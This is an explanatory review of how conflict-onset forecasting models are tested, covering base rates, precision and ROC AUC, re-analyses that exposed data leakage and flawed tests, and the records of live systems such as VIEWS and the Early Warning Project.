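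Almost 90% of onsets come within two years of earlier violence, whereas most quiet months belong to countries that have been at peace for much longer. The ROC AUC compares each onset with each quiet month, so it typically compares a country where fighting stopped recently with one that has had no violence for decades. The date of the last death is enough to rank such a pair correctly.

The hard cases are too few to change the overall figure much. The width of their confidence intervals suggests roughly 30 hard onsets in the whole test, out of about 1,000 in total, assuming onsets were spread evenly over the years. Raising the ROC AUC from 0.53 to 0.79 for 3% of onsets raises the overall figure by less than 0.01. A researcher who looked only at the first column would have discarded the news data.

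Precision falls more than ROC AUC between all cases and the hard cases. At a threshold of 4.7%, which Mueller and Rauh took from a calculation of costs, 16% of warnings over all cases were right. The model issued about 25 warnings a month, or about 4,700 over the test, of which about 750 were right. With about 1,000 onsets in the period, recall was around 70%. For the hard cases, ROC AUC was 0.79. If the scores for onsets and non-onsets follow bell curves of equal width, this gives a false positive rate of 12.7% at 50% recall. At a base rate of 0.2%, precision is then 0.8%, or about 130 warnings for each onset caught.

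In Lesotho, the model's forecast risk rose above the threshold in 2014 and stayed high through a political crisis that included a reported coup attempt. No conflict death followed, so every month of warning was a false alarm. In Belarus, the model gave no warning before the onset that UCDP recorded in August 2020. In Tunisia and Cameroon, it warned for a long time before violence began. Monthly scoring counts most of those warnings as false alarms, although a government could have used the time to prepare.

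Mueller and Rauh also added standard predictors to the model, such as political institutions, child mortality and conflicts in neighbouring countries, but none consistently improved it. Forecasting a year ahead instead of a month raised the ROC AUC to 0.96 for all cases but lowered it to 0.73 for the hard ones. A longer window makes it even easier to forecast that a recently violent country will have more violence.

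### Predicting where but not when in Colombia and Indonesia

For *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (2022), Bazzi, Blair and colleagues chose Colombia and Indonesia because both countries have some of the richest local data on violence anywhere. They had more than 350 predictors for each of about 1,000 Colombian municipalities and more than 400 for each Indonesian subdistrict, including terrain, ethnic composition, rainfall, drug prices and election results. They trained four kinds of machine learning model on past years and averaged the models' forecasts for the next year.

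Bazzi and colleagues explain in their 2019 working paper that onset has no natural definition at this scale, because local event data show no clear break between peace and conflict. They instead forecast three outcomes. The table gives the share of subdistrict-years or municipality-years with each outcome and the ROC AUC of the averaged forecast.

| Outcome in the next year | Indonesia, base rate | Indonesia, ROC AUC | Colombia, base rate | Colombia, ROC AUC |
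|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violent event | About 50% | 0.81 | About 33% | 0.85 |
| Five or more events | About 10% | 0.94 | About 8% | 0.92 |
| Large increase over the previous year | 3.3% | 0.84 | 4.4% | 0.80 |

The third outcome, a rise of one standard deviation, is the closest to an onset. That is a rise of 4.7 events in Indonesia and 3.4 in Colombia. The ROC AUCs are 0.84 and 0.80. If the scores for cases with and without such a rise follow bell curves of equal width, these AUCs correspond to a precision at 50% recall of 18% in Indonesia and 16% in Colombia, about 5 and 4 times the base rates.

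But the models got these scores by identifying violent places. Bazzi and colleagues refitted them with only predictors that never change during the study, such as terrain and distance from major cities. For large increases in violence in Indonesia, the ROC AUC was still 0.84, compared with 0.78 for predictors that do change. Mountainous, remote districts have more violence and therefore more sudden rises in violence, so a model can rank them highly every year and often be right. The models did poorly at forecasting how far a district's violence would depart from its own average. Data on natural disasters, commodity prices and weather seldom improved the forecasts, although other studies have found that some of these shocks cause violence.

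Bazzi and colleagues conclude that even this best case falls short of a workable early-warning system. A security ministry could use such forecasts to decide where to station people permanently, but they would be of little help in deciding when to send more. The researchers suggest that longer records might help, because the data contain too few past shocks for the models to learn what follows them. But their forecasts did not clearly improve as the training data grew from six years to twelve in Indonesia or fourteen in Colombia.

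### Grid-level models

Much recent work forecasts violence in small map squares. *The Currents of Conflict*, by Simon Polichinel von der Maase of PRIO, forecasts whether each square in Africa will have any deaths from fighting that involves a government in a given month. The model uses only data on past violence, which it projects forward in time and outward in space. Von der Maase fitted it to data from 1990 to 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 to 2017.

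The same forecasts had a ROC AUC of 0.93 and an average precision of 0.27. The ROC AUC is high because it is easy to rank the front line of a war above an empty stretch of the Sahara. Averaged over all levels of recall, about a quarter of warnings were right. If about 0.4% of squares have a death in a given month, as in the data that Mittermaier and colleagues used for Africa and the Middle East, a model with no skill would have an average precision of 0.004, so 0.27 is nearly 70 times as high.

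Von der Maase compared the model with VIEWS on the same data. It beat every component of VIEWS and, in the first three months, also the full ensemble, which uses hundreds more predictors. The ensemble was slightly better over all 36 months. Von der Maase (2025) then introduced a neural network in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* that treats the monthly maps as frames of a film and learns to predict the next ones. It covers three types of violence, again using only past conflict, and scores better than earlier systems on all of them.

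Neither result is much evidence about forecasting onset, because the target is any violence, and most squares with violence also had violence nearby or in the recent past. A model that relies entirely on past conflict has no information to use where there has been none, as happened with Mueller and Rauh's history model in the hard cases.

### Onset tests from 2025

Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, show how a test with few onsets can mislead. They forecast conflict onset by country-month in about 60 countries, using predictors that include monthly counts of arrests, censorship and declarations of martial law from news reports. They first tested their model in the usual way, on the last six months of data. Only one conflict began in that period, in Mali in September 2023, and the model ranked it first, so the ROC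 AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve were both 1.0.

They then repeated the test many times, each time training on all the data up to a given date and forecasting the next quarter. This covered 67 onsets instead of one. Three months ahead, the ROC AUC fell to 0.68 and the precision-recall area to 0.03. Six months ahead, the figures were 0.61 and 0.02. Onsets make up about 1% of country-months, so 0.03 is three times the no-skill level. If the model's scores for months with and without an onset follow bell curves of equal width, a ROC AUC of 0.68 gives a precision of about 2% at 50% recall.

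The model's probabilities were also badly off. Its Brier score three months ahead was 0.07, where 0 is perfect. A forecaster who gave every country the base rate of 1% every month would have scored 0.01, and one who gave every country about 25% would have scored 0.07. The model may still rank countries usefully, but its stated risks are far too high, which often happens when developers give rare events extra weight in training.

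Soltani and colleagues used the same approach to forecast when the US State Department would newly advise Americans against travel to a country, which happened in 1.4% of country-months. The ROC AUC was 0.87 and the precision-recall area was 0.26. When they also counted forecasts that were one month early or late as correct, the precision-recall area rose to 0.54, for the reasons given in the section on time units. Advisories are probably easier to forecast than wars because officials issue them in response to trouble that newspapers have already reported. They cover disease and natural disasters as well as violence, and many were issued in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

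In the master's thesis *Beyond Closed Doors*, Zakotianskyi (2025) tried to match the forecasts of conflictforecast.org with open data and software. The models forecast whether an onset, as the site defines it, would occur in the next 12 months. Months in which a conflict was already under way were excluded. Averaged over test years from 2018 to 2023, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.732 for the best open model and 0.729 for the site's model. For hard onsets, defined as those after at least five years of peace, the best open model scored 0.218 and the site's model 0.236.

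The difference of 0.003 over all onsets is too small to matter. Zakotianskyi tried several lengths for the tuning period and kept the one that scored best on the test years. The scores for the different lengths ranged from 0.702 to 0.718, so this choice alone could produce a larger advantage than the one he reports. The fall from 0.73 to about 0.2 matters much more, and it occurred for every model he tested on these data.

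One of his results differs from Mueller and Rauh's. For hard onsets between 2018 and 2023, the site's model built on past violence and other historical data scored higher than its news model, which scored 0.154. In the earlier test, history alone was useless in the hard cases. The difference may arise because the site's historical model has more predictors and its hard cases require only five years of peace, not ten. The earlier advantage of news may also have been partly luck, because there were few hard onsets.

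### Language models and other tests from 2026

Some recent papers test how well large language models forecast conflict. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested two, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, on whether conflicts would escalate. In seven countries with little news coverage, 53 of 210 cases were escalations. Without any supplied evidence, Llama predicted escalation every time, so its recall was 100% and its precision equaled the base rate of 25%, a lift of 1. GPT-4o had a recall of 60% and a precision of 22%, a lift of 0.9. Llama still had the higher F1 (0.40 against 0.32), because F1 favors constant warnings when positives are this common. Both models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what later ones can do.

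*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) also forecasts escalation. A case is positive if deaths in the next 14 days exceed 130% of the recent two-week level. The 310 test cases come from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and 21% are positive. A random warning would therefore be right about one time in five, compared with one time in 500 in a test of hard onsets by country-month.

Researchers can also make a test easier through their choice of countries. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) uses monthly data on 191 countries but drops any country that was at peace in more than 99% of months or had fewer than five months of conflict. A new war would be most surprising in those countries. The rule also relies on hindsight, since a country that had been peaceful for thirty years stays in the data only if it later had a conflict, which forecasters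 could not have known at the time.

### Results side by side

The table lists the onset tests for which precision, recall and lift are known or can be estimated. The first three cover country-years and the others cover country-months.

| Test | What begins | Threshold | Base rate | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Heuristics, 2000–2009 | Civil war | 10% risk | About 2.5% | 5.8% | 38% | 2.3 |
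| Goldstone and colleagues, two years ahead | War, genocide or regime collapse | Equal error rates | 1.9% | 7% | 80% | 3.8 |
| Mueller and Rauh, 2016 | War with 1,000 deaths | 20% false positive rate | 2% | 8% | 90% | 4.2 |
| Mueller and Rauh, all cases | Any conflict death | 4.7% risk | 3.8% | 16% | About 70% | 4.2 |
| Mueller and Rauh, hard cases | Any conflict death after ten years of peace | Set for 50% recall | 0.2% | 0.8% | 50% | 3.9 |
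| Soltani and colleagues, three months ahead | Conflict with 25 deaths | Set for 50% recall | About 1% | 2% | 50% | 2 |

Only in the first row do both precision and recall come from published counts, and its base rate and lift assume data on about 160 countries. The second and third rows are each calculated from a point on a ROC curve, and the fourth combines a published precision with an estimated recall. The last two rows depend on bell curves that may not fit the real scores. The maximum possible lift also falls as warnings become more frequent. Goldstone and colleagues' threshold produces warnings for about a fifth of all country-years, which limits lift to about 5. A lift of 3.8 at 80% recall is therefore close to the maximum for that many warnings, while a lift of 3.9 at 50% recall is only about half the maximum for its smaller number of warnings.

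Precision varies twentyfold in this table, but lift varies only about twofold, because most of the difference in precision comes from how common the event is. Mueller and Rauh's 16% precision over all cases therefore does not mean that their model is twenty times better over all cases than in the hard ones.

The table leaves out results for forecasts of other outcomes. The grid-level models forecast whether there will be violence, including in wars that have lasted for years. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that 77 countries, or 40%, had at least one conflict death in the 12 months to July 2025, so a forecaster who warned about every country would have had a precision of 40%. The studies of Colombia and Indonesia and the language-model tests measure increases in violence, often in places that were already violent.

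Zakotianskyi's scores are for onsets, but they come from overlapping 12-month windows, which make positives more common. A precision-recall area of 0.73 can't be converted into a lift without the base rate. He also warns against comparing his scores across datasets, because VIEWS and conflictforecast.org use different death counts even where they define the outcome similarly.

Models that forecast the number of deaths have no precision or recall until someone chooses how many forecast deaths count as a warning. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares such a model with VIEWS over four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023. The comparison is uneven because VIEWS published its forecasts before the outcomes were known and had tuned them for horizons of up to 36 months, while the new model forecast only six months ahead and its developers could already see the outcomes.

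## Re-analyses that changed published results

Tests on past data can overstate a model's performance in ways that readers cannot see in the published paper. Several research teams have re-run published tests of conflict models using the original data and code. In the best-documented case, the ROC AUC of a model of civil war onset fell from 0.97 to 0.73 as critics corrected the test step by step.

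### A model that seemed to predict nearly every civil war

*Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2016) tested a random forest against three well-known logistic regression models on 7,140 country-years. Civil wars began in 116 of them, or 1.6%. Logistic regression, the standard method in the field, multiplies each risk factor by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The random forest had a ROC AUC of 0.91, and the logistic models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. Muchlinski and colleagues also reported that, in a test on years after 2000, the forest predicted nine of twenty onsets and the logistic models predicted none.

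Muchlinski and colleagues reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 for their random forest. This figure came from ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. But Wang (2018), in a comment published under the same title, noticed that the ROC curve printed in the article had an area of 0.97. Muchlinski and colleagues had drawn that curve by training the forest on the whole dataset and then scoring it on the same country-years. They had also written that the forest predicted nearly every onset, but it missed a substantial number when Wang redrew the plots with cross-validation.

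Wang also found that the forest's average stated risk was 33.6%, about 21 times the true rate, which helps to explain the nine-to-none result. At a threshold such as 50%, risks this inflated trigger many warnings, while a logistic model's realistic risks trigger hardly any. If the inflation shifted the log odds of every case by the same amount, a forest estimate of 50% meant a true risk of roughly 3%. A fairer comparison would lower the logistic models' threshold until they issued as many warnings as the forest.

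The test on later years had a worse problem, which Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018) found in the posted code and described in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*. The code never applied the model to the new data, which lacked some of the variables the model needed. Instead, it drew 737 probabilities at random from the forest's scores on its own training data and attached them to 737 later country-years. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg then ran a proper test, training on 1945 to 1989 and forecasting 1990 to 2000. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.43 on the training data and 0.07 on the later years.

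In their reply, *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Muchlinski and colleagues (2018) admitted that the figures were wrong. They said they had run the test on later years, but that a member of the team had posted the wrong code and data and then lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the test and got results very similar to those in the article. They also objected to splitting the data at 1989, because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars unusually sharply. They stood by their findings and pointed out that Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) had also split the data at 1989 and still found that random forests did better than logistic regression.

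The break in 1989 may explain part of the low score, but anyone forecasting in 1989 would have faced it too. The support from Colaresi and Mahmood turned out to be weaker than it looked, because they had used the same data file.

### Leakage through the missing values

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found an error that both critics had missed and that remained in the rebuilt code. The error was leakage, in which a model learns from information that would be unhelpful or unavailable when forecasting. It came from how Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values.

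"Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset Data" (2016) filled gaps in the training and test data together, using software that had access to the outcome column. If a country's agricultural exports were missing for some year, the software entered a figure typical of war if a war had begun and a figure typical of peace if not. The model's forecasts therefore relied on data that already included information about the outcome. In the test set for the years after 2000, more than 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all.

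The error also favoured random forests. The filled-in values for peaceful years sat in a narrow band, which a decision tree can pick out but a logistic model cannot, because it can learn only that risk rises or falls with a variable.

To measure the effect, Kapoor and Narayanan simulated 1,000 onsets and 1,000 non-onsets with a single predictor whose average differed by one standard deviation between the groups. The best possible rule classifies about 69% of such cases correctly. They deleted a growing share of the predictor's values, from 0% to 95%, filled them in as Muchlinski and colleagues had done, and trained a random forest. The forest appeared to perform better as they deleted more values.

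When Kapoor and Narayanan filled in the missing values in the real test set using only the training data, the random forest's ROC AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.64, below the best logistic model's 0.68. This does not show that logistic regression is better because, as they acknowledge, a dataset with 95% of its values missing is a poor test of any model.

Better evidence comes from the main dataset, where about 17% of the values were missing. Wang, too, used the version with those values filled in, and reported that boosted trees, which are built in sequence so that each corrects the last, did even better than the random forest. The table gives ROC AUCs from Kapoor and Narayanan's corrections of Wang's results.

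| Test | Random forest | Boosted trees (AdaBoost) | Logistic model (Hegre and Sambanis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, gaps filled for all data together | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Cross-validation, gaps filled separately | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Tested only on years after 1988, gaps filled separately | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The logistic model's score hardly changes. The last row differs from the second because ordinary cross-validation shuffles the years, so a model can be trained on data from 1995 and tested on data from 1975.

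If the scores for onsets and non-onsets follow normal distributions with equal variance and the base rate is 1.6%, the drop in the random forest's area under the ROC curve from 0.92 to 0.73 would lower its precision at 50% recall from 26% to 4%. Wang's areas under the precision-recall curve for boosted trees, 0.32 and 0.36, also come from the leaked data.

Kapoor and Narayanan systematically searched recent work on predicting civil war and found twelve papers that tested their models on held-out data and shared complete code and data. Four of the twelve contained leakage, and only those four claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression. After correction, the score of Colaresi and Mahmood's best random forest fell from 0.91 to 0.75, below the 0.79 of a logistic model published in 2003.

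The last of the four, by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), had a different kind of leak. Its predictors included variables such as the duration of the war, which has a value only if there is a war. The best models were right in 99.0% of country-years before correction and 97.5% after. The outcome was whether a war was under way, not whether one began, so a rule that repeats the previous year's outcome is also right in 97.5%.

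### Balanced test sets

Even with no leakage through the predictors, a test can inflate precision if onsets are more common in the test set than in reality. The model in the running example, with 50% recall and a 5.8% false positive rate, has a precision of 15% at the true base rate. Its precision would be about 90% on a test set made up of all 30 onsets and a random 30 of the 1,470 quiet country-years.

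Precision also becomes erratic, because it depends on how many of the 30 quiet years happen to trigger a warning. In about one draw in six, none do, so precision is 100%.

Balancing the data before splitting them is a mistake because it also balances the test data. Balancing only the training data avoids this problem. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg demonstrate the mistake with 2,000 artificial cases, 5% of them positive, and 90 predictors. The predictors are pure noise, so the true ROC AUC is 0.5 and the true area under the precision-recall curve is 0.05.

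The re-analysis compared random forests trained in six ways. Three gave scores close to the truth: a test on held-out data, ordinary cross-validation, and cross-validation that removed surplus negatives from the training parts only. Removing surplus negatives from the whole dataset before cross-validation raised every score. The worst inflation came from tuning the model by cross-validation on balanced data and then reporting its score on the data used to train it, when the same model did no better than chance on fresh data.

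Balancing the data by duplicating onsets is even riskier. If a researcher does this before splitting the data, copies of the same onset can end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can predict the test copies correctly by memorising the training ones.

### Blair and Sambanis's escalation model

In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) used ICEWS event data to test whether theory helps forecasters. They built an "escalation" model from theories about how disputes between governments and their opponents turn violent. The model had a ROC AUC of 0.82 for one-month windows and 0.85 for six-month windows. They reported that it outperformed four models built more mechanically, without such theories, and models based on countries' structural characteristics.

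Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, objected that Blair and Sambanis had calculated the areas under smoothed ROC curves. The test period had only 11 onsets, so the unsmoothed curve rises in 11 steps. Smoothing replaces these steps with the curve that would result if the scores were normally distributed. Beger, Morgan and Ward also found errors in the implementation of two of the structural models. After they corrected the errors and used the unsmoothed curves, the ranking reversed, and several of the mechanical models beat the escalation model.

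Blair and Sambanis (2021), in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, called this claim false. They argued that the critics' conclusions all depended on whether the curve was smoothed, which they considered a minor and subjective technical choice. In an extended analysis, their model did as well as or better than the alternatives on a range of measures.

The critics have the better case on the technical question. The area under the actual curve can be calculated without assuming how the scores are distributed. Smoothing can reduce noise if the scores fit the assumed bell curves, but 11 onsets are too few to check whether they do. If the choice of curve changes which model scores higher, the test does not show which model is better.

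Kapoor and Narayanan compared the escalation model with each of the four mechanical models, using the smoothed curves that favour Blair and Sambanis. None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.47. The 95% confidence interval for the escalation model's ROC AUC was 0.66 to 0.95 for one-month windows and 0.64 to 0.93 for six-month windows. One of the mechanical models had an interval of 0.68 to 0.93 for six-month windows.

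An interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for the area under the ROC curve (AUC) includes both nearly useless and excellent models. The test set had 11 onsets in 15,744 country-months, a base rate of 0.07%. If the model's scores for months with and without an onset follow normal distributions of equal variance, a model that catches half the onsets would issue about 30 warnings for each onset it caught at an AUC of 0.95, and about 800 at an AUC of 0.66.

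### The list of thirty countries

Blair and Sambanis also published, before the outcomes were known, a list of the 30 countries with the highest risk of civil war onset in the first half of 2016. They presented such forecasts as rare, but Beger, Morgan and Ward replied that several prominent projects had issued them routinely for years. Beger, Morgan and Ward found that Blair and Sambanis had scored the list by incidence (whether a civil war was under way), although the model was supposed to forecast onset.

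Counting wars already under way as onsets can greatly increase measured precision, because countries at war tend to rank high on any list of risky places and can add many "hits". The 15,744 country-months match 164 countries over eight years, and 11 onsets in that time is about 0.7 per half-year. Even a perfect half-year list of 30 countries would contain only 0.7 onsets on average, a precision of about 2%.

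Even correct scoring of the list could provide very little evidence for or against the model. At that onset rate, about half of all six-month periods have no onset anywhere, so every list for those periods has zero precision and undefined recall. When there is one onset, a random list of 30 countries would include the affected country 18% of the time. A forecaster would have to publish such lists for many years before the hits could provide much evidence about the model.

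### The Goldstone model on later years

A model can pass a sound test and still do worse afterwards. *The Future Is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth, Hendrix and Moyer, 2020) re-tested the four-variable instability model of Goldstone and colleagues, which had classified more than 80% of cases correctly. The model's predictive power varied a good deal over time. It peaked between 1995 and 2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used to validate it, and was lower in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies the model had rated fairly low-risk, did not account for the whole decline.

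The re-test suggests that the causes of instability change, so a relationship fitted to the Cold War and the 1990s may weaken. The original validation score may also have been high by chance. The data contain only about 29 onsets a decade, so recall would have to drop by about 20 percentage points between two decades before chance became an unlikely explanation. Refitting the model on recent years helps if the causes have changed, but it doesn't correct a score that was too high to begin with.

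### How much twenty onsets can settle

If a model catches 10 of 20 onsets, its measured recall is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%, since a model with a true recall anywhere in that range could plausibly have caught 10. The interval narrows slowly as onsets are added, to 33% to 67% with 15 of 30 caught and 40% to 60% with 50 of 100. Narrowing it to five points either side takes about 385 onsets, or about 130 years at three onsets a year.

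Precision is uncertain too. In the running example, 15 correct warnings out of 100 give an interval of 9% to 23%. This is far above the 2% base rate, so the test is enough to show that the model beats guessing, but not that it beats another model with a precision of 12%.

Two models tested on the same onsets can be compared a little more precisely, because the onsets that both catch or both miss can be ignored. Suppose model A catches 12 of 20 onsets and model B catches 8, with seven caught only by A and three only by B. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as nine to one about 2% of the time.

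The next table applies this to four of the disputed papers. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a single model with a ROC AUC of 0.80.

| Paper | Onsets in the test set | Published gap in ROC AUC between models | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and Sambanis | 11 | 0.03 | ±0.16 |
| Muchlinski and colleagues, years after 2000 | 19 | 0.04 | ±0.12 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 29 | 0.02 | ±0.10 |
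| Wang | 116 | 0.14 | ±0.05 |

In the first three rows, the gap is much smaller than the margin. A gap between models tested on the same onsets can be estimated somewhat more precisely than the margin suggests, but with so few onsets, differences of 0.02 to 0.04 are too small to show which model is better.

The gap Wang reported was nearly three times the margin of error, but it shrank to 0.01 after Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leakage. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which onsets fall into the test set, but not for flaws in the test itself, such as leakage.

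These intervals are also too narrow if onsets cluster. Five linked uprisings in one region in one year carry less information than five unrelated wars. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole countries or whole years instead of single cases.

### What a sound test reports

Nine of the 12 papers that Kapoor and Narayanan examined gave neither a confidence interval nor a significance test when comparing models. Their remedy for leakage is a "model info sheet", in which researchers justify three things: that the test data played no part in building the model, that each predictor is legitimate, and that the test cases resemble those the claim is about. For forecasts of conflict onset, a reader would need at least the following:

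- The number of onsets, non-onsets, warnings and hits in the test set. All the measures at that threshold follow from these counts, and so do rough confidence intervals.
- The base rate in the test set and in real use, if they differ.
- The last date of the training data and the first date of the test data, and whether the researchers filled gaps, chose predictors, tuned settings and set the threshold without looking at the test years.
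- Whether the outcome is onset or incidence, and how many onsets came in countries with recent violence.
- The score of a simple logistic model and of a rule based only on past conflict, on the same cases.
- The range of scores over several test periods, especially if the researchers could choose where to split the data.

A paper can state all this and still report wrong results. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found the random draws only by reading the article and its code together, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have caught any of the four leaks from the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan excluded three other papers that met their search criteria because complete code and data had not been shared.

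## Forecasts issued before the event

Live forecasts avoid most of the errors in the re-analysed tests. If forecasters publish before anyone knows the outcome, nothing about the outcome can leak into the model, and nobody can choose the test period or the threshold afterwards. But live testing is slow, because the record grows by only a few onsets a year, whereas researchers can test a model on thirty past years in an afternoon.

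Developers also keep changing their models, so each version has only a short record of forecasts. The Early Warning Project, which ranks countries by their risk of mass killing, revised its data and methods in 2017, and its *Methodology* advises against comparing rankings from 2014 to 2016 directly with later ones. VIEWS began publishing monthly forecasts of the probability of conflict in Africa in July 2018. In 2022 it switched to forecasting numbers of deaths, using a model described in its *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022). As a result, most published accuracy figures for live systems still come from tests on past data.

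### Two monthly systems

Conflictforecast.org went live in July 2021. Mueller and Rauh point out that only forecasts published since then are true forecasts. Those for earlier months are tests on past data. Mueller and colleagues evaluate 12-month forecasts from January 2010 to August 2022, so only 14 of the 152 monthly sets of forecasts, or 9%, were published in real time.

The model forecasts outbreaks of armed conflict, using a per-capita definition. Over all onsets, precision was above 80% at a recall of just over 50%. For every 100 country-months with an onset ahead, the model flagged about 50 and raised at most 13 false alarms. For onsets after more than 60 months of peace, precision was only about 20% at 20% recall, so for every 100 country-months with such an onset ahead, the model flagged 20 and raised about 80 false alarms. The base rate after that much peace is a few per cent.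 If it was 3%, the lift (precision divided by base rate) was about 7.

The ROC AUC was stable from year to year, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when news coverage changed sharply. This suggests that the live forecasts will perform similarly, but 14 months contain too few hard onsets to confirm it.

Mueller and colleagues published a fully live result for grid squares, covering three monthly issues from 2022. Each issue forecast whether a square would have at least one battle death in the next 12 months. The ROC AUC was 0.97, and precision was 75% at 50% recall. If the scores of squares with and without deaths follow bell curves of equal width, these figures imply a base rate of about 2%. The three issues cover largely the same year of fighting, so they amount to little more than one test. The target also includes squares where a war was already under way.

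VIEWS has a longer record. Hegre (2020) compares its forecasts for July 2018 to December 2019 with earlier out-of-sample tests for 2015 to 2017 and finds that the system performed well. That is good evidence against hidden leakage in the tests. It is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting onsets, because most of the conflict in those months was in countries where conflict was nearly constant, such as Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

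VIEWS forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 show a typical pattern of false alarms. The system forecast more than seven deaths in 19 grid squares, but only 7 squares had that many, so precision was at most 37% (7 of 19). *The geometry of conflict* likens the forecast to a blurred copy of the previous year's violence and calls it a clear overprediction. The paper's own model flagged 8 squares.

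Some false alarms come from treating an expected number of deaths as a warning. Suppose ten grid squares each have a 10% chance of 100 deaths and otherwise have none. The expected number is 10 deaths in every square, so all ten forecasts exceed a warning threshold of seven. On average, only one square will have any deaths, so a user will see nine false alarms even though the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

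### How the choice of death count affects a live score

ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, publishes monthly forecasts through its Conflict Alert System (CAST). CAST forecasts the number of violent events rather than the onset of conflict, so users have to decide how many forecast events count as a warning.

A user who relies on ACLED data cannot compare the results directly with VIEWS or conflictforecast.org, which use UCDP data. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* (Murphy, Sharpe and Huang, 2024) gives an extreme example. ACLED recorded 6,739 civilians killed in Mexico in 2021, while UCDP recorded 28, because ACLED counts killings by unnamed armed groups and UCDP does not. A warning about civilian deaths in Mexico that year could therefore count as a hit under ACLED and a false alarm under UCDP.

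### A list of thirty countries

The Early Warning Project, a joint effort of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, has published a yearly assessment of the risk of mass killing since 2014. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* summarises the definition of a mass killing as armed groups killing at least 1,000 non-combatants within a year because of their group identity. The project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2022–23* (2022) gives an average of one or two new cases a year. Its December 2025 assessment covers 168 countries, so the base rate is about 0.6% to 1.2% per country per year.

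The Early Warning Project publishes a risk of new mass killing for every country and, according to its *About the Statistical Risk Assessment*, treats the top 30 as high risk. In its 2020 out-of-sample tests, about two in three countries with a new mass killing had been in the top 30 for the year it began. With 1.5 new cases a year, a list of 30 therefore gives about one correct warning and 29 false alarms a year, and misses about one case every two years. Recall is 67% and precision 3.3%. A random list of 30 would contain 18% of the cases, so the lift is 3.7.

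The length of the list determines the trade-off between precision and recall. The next table assumes 1.5 new cases a year among 168 countries and bell curves of equal width, fitted to the two-in-three figure.

| Countries on the list | Cases caught per decade, out of 15 | Recall | Precision | Years with no correct warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 41% | 6.2% | 54% |
| 20 | 9 | 57% | 4.3% | 43% |
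| 30 | 10 | 67% | 3.3% | 37% |
| 50 | 12 | 80% | 2.4% | 30% |

Going from 10 countries to 30 catches about four more cases per decade and adds about 196 false alarms. Even a perfect model could not exceed 5% precision with a list of 30, since there are only 1.5 cases a year to find. (Blair and Sambanis's list of 30 countries had the same problem.)

A fixed probability threshold produces more warnings in a dangerous year and fewer in a calm one, while a fixed list always has 30 countries. In a calm year the list includes countries with very little risk, and in a bad year the country ranked 31st gets no warning, however high its risk. The advantage of a list is that users know in advance how many countries they will have to study.

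The project's estimated risks are much lower than "high risk" suggests. In the December 2025 assessment, India ranked fourth with a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026. In another year's assessment, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum gave Afghanistan the highest risk, 6.5%, so the list's expected precision was below 6.5% by the forecasters' own estimates.

The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* notes that a model that never forecast a mass killing would be about 99% accurate. It evaluates the project's model on four measures and concludes that the model does well on three but is imprecise. It describes precision as how often the model wrongly forecast a mass killing when none occurred, which sounds more like the false positive rate.

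*A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (The Monkey Cage, 2015), written by the project's own forecasters, reports that Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan all ranked among the highest-risk countries before state-led mass killings began there. A random list of 30 countries would include all three less than 1% of the time. But with only three cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 29% to 100%, and the forecasters said it was too soon to grade the system. The killings in Egypt in August 2013 and the outbreak of war in South Sudan that December also came before the first yearly assessment in 2014, so these two cases are evidence about the model more than about its published lists.

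### Leadership changes in 2014 and violence in Liberia

Beger and colleagues also issued their forecasts of irregular leadership changes for April to September 2014 in advance. Such changes occur in 0.17% of country-months, so about 1% of countries can be expected to have one in any half-year, or between one and two events worldwide.

The highest risk, 28%, was for Ukraine, which chose its new president in a regular election in May, so that warning was a false alarm. In Thailand, the army seized power on 22 May. The forecasters published probabilities, not a list of warnings, so whether the Thailand forecast counts as a hit depends on the threshold a user sets. With one clear event in the window, recall can only be 0% or 100%. The Ukrainian false alarm is equally weak evidence, because an event forecast at 28% should not happen about three times in four.

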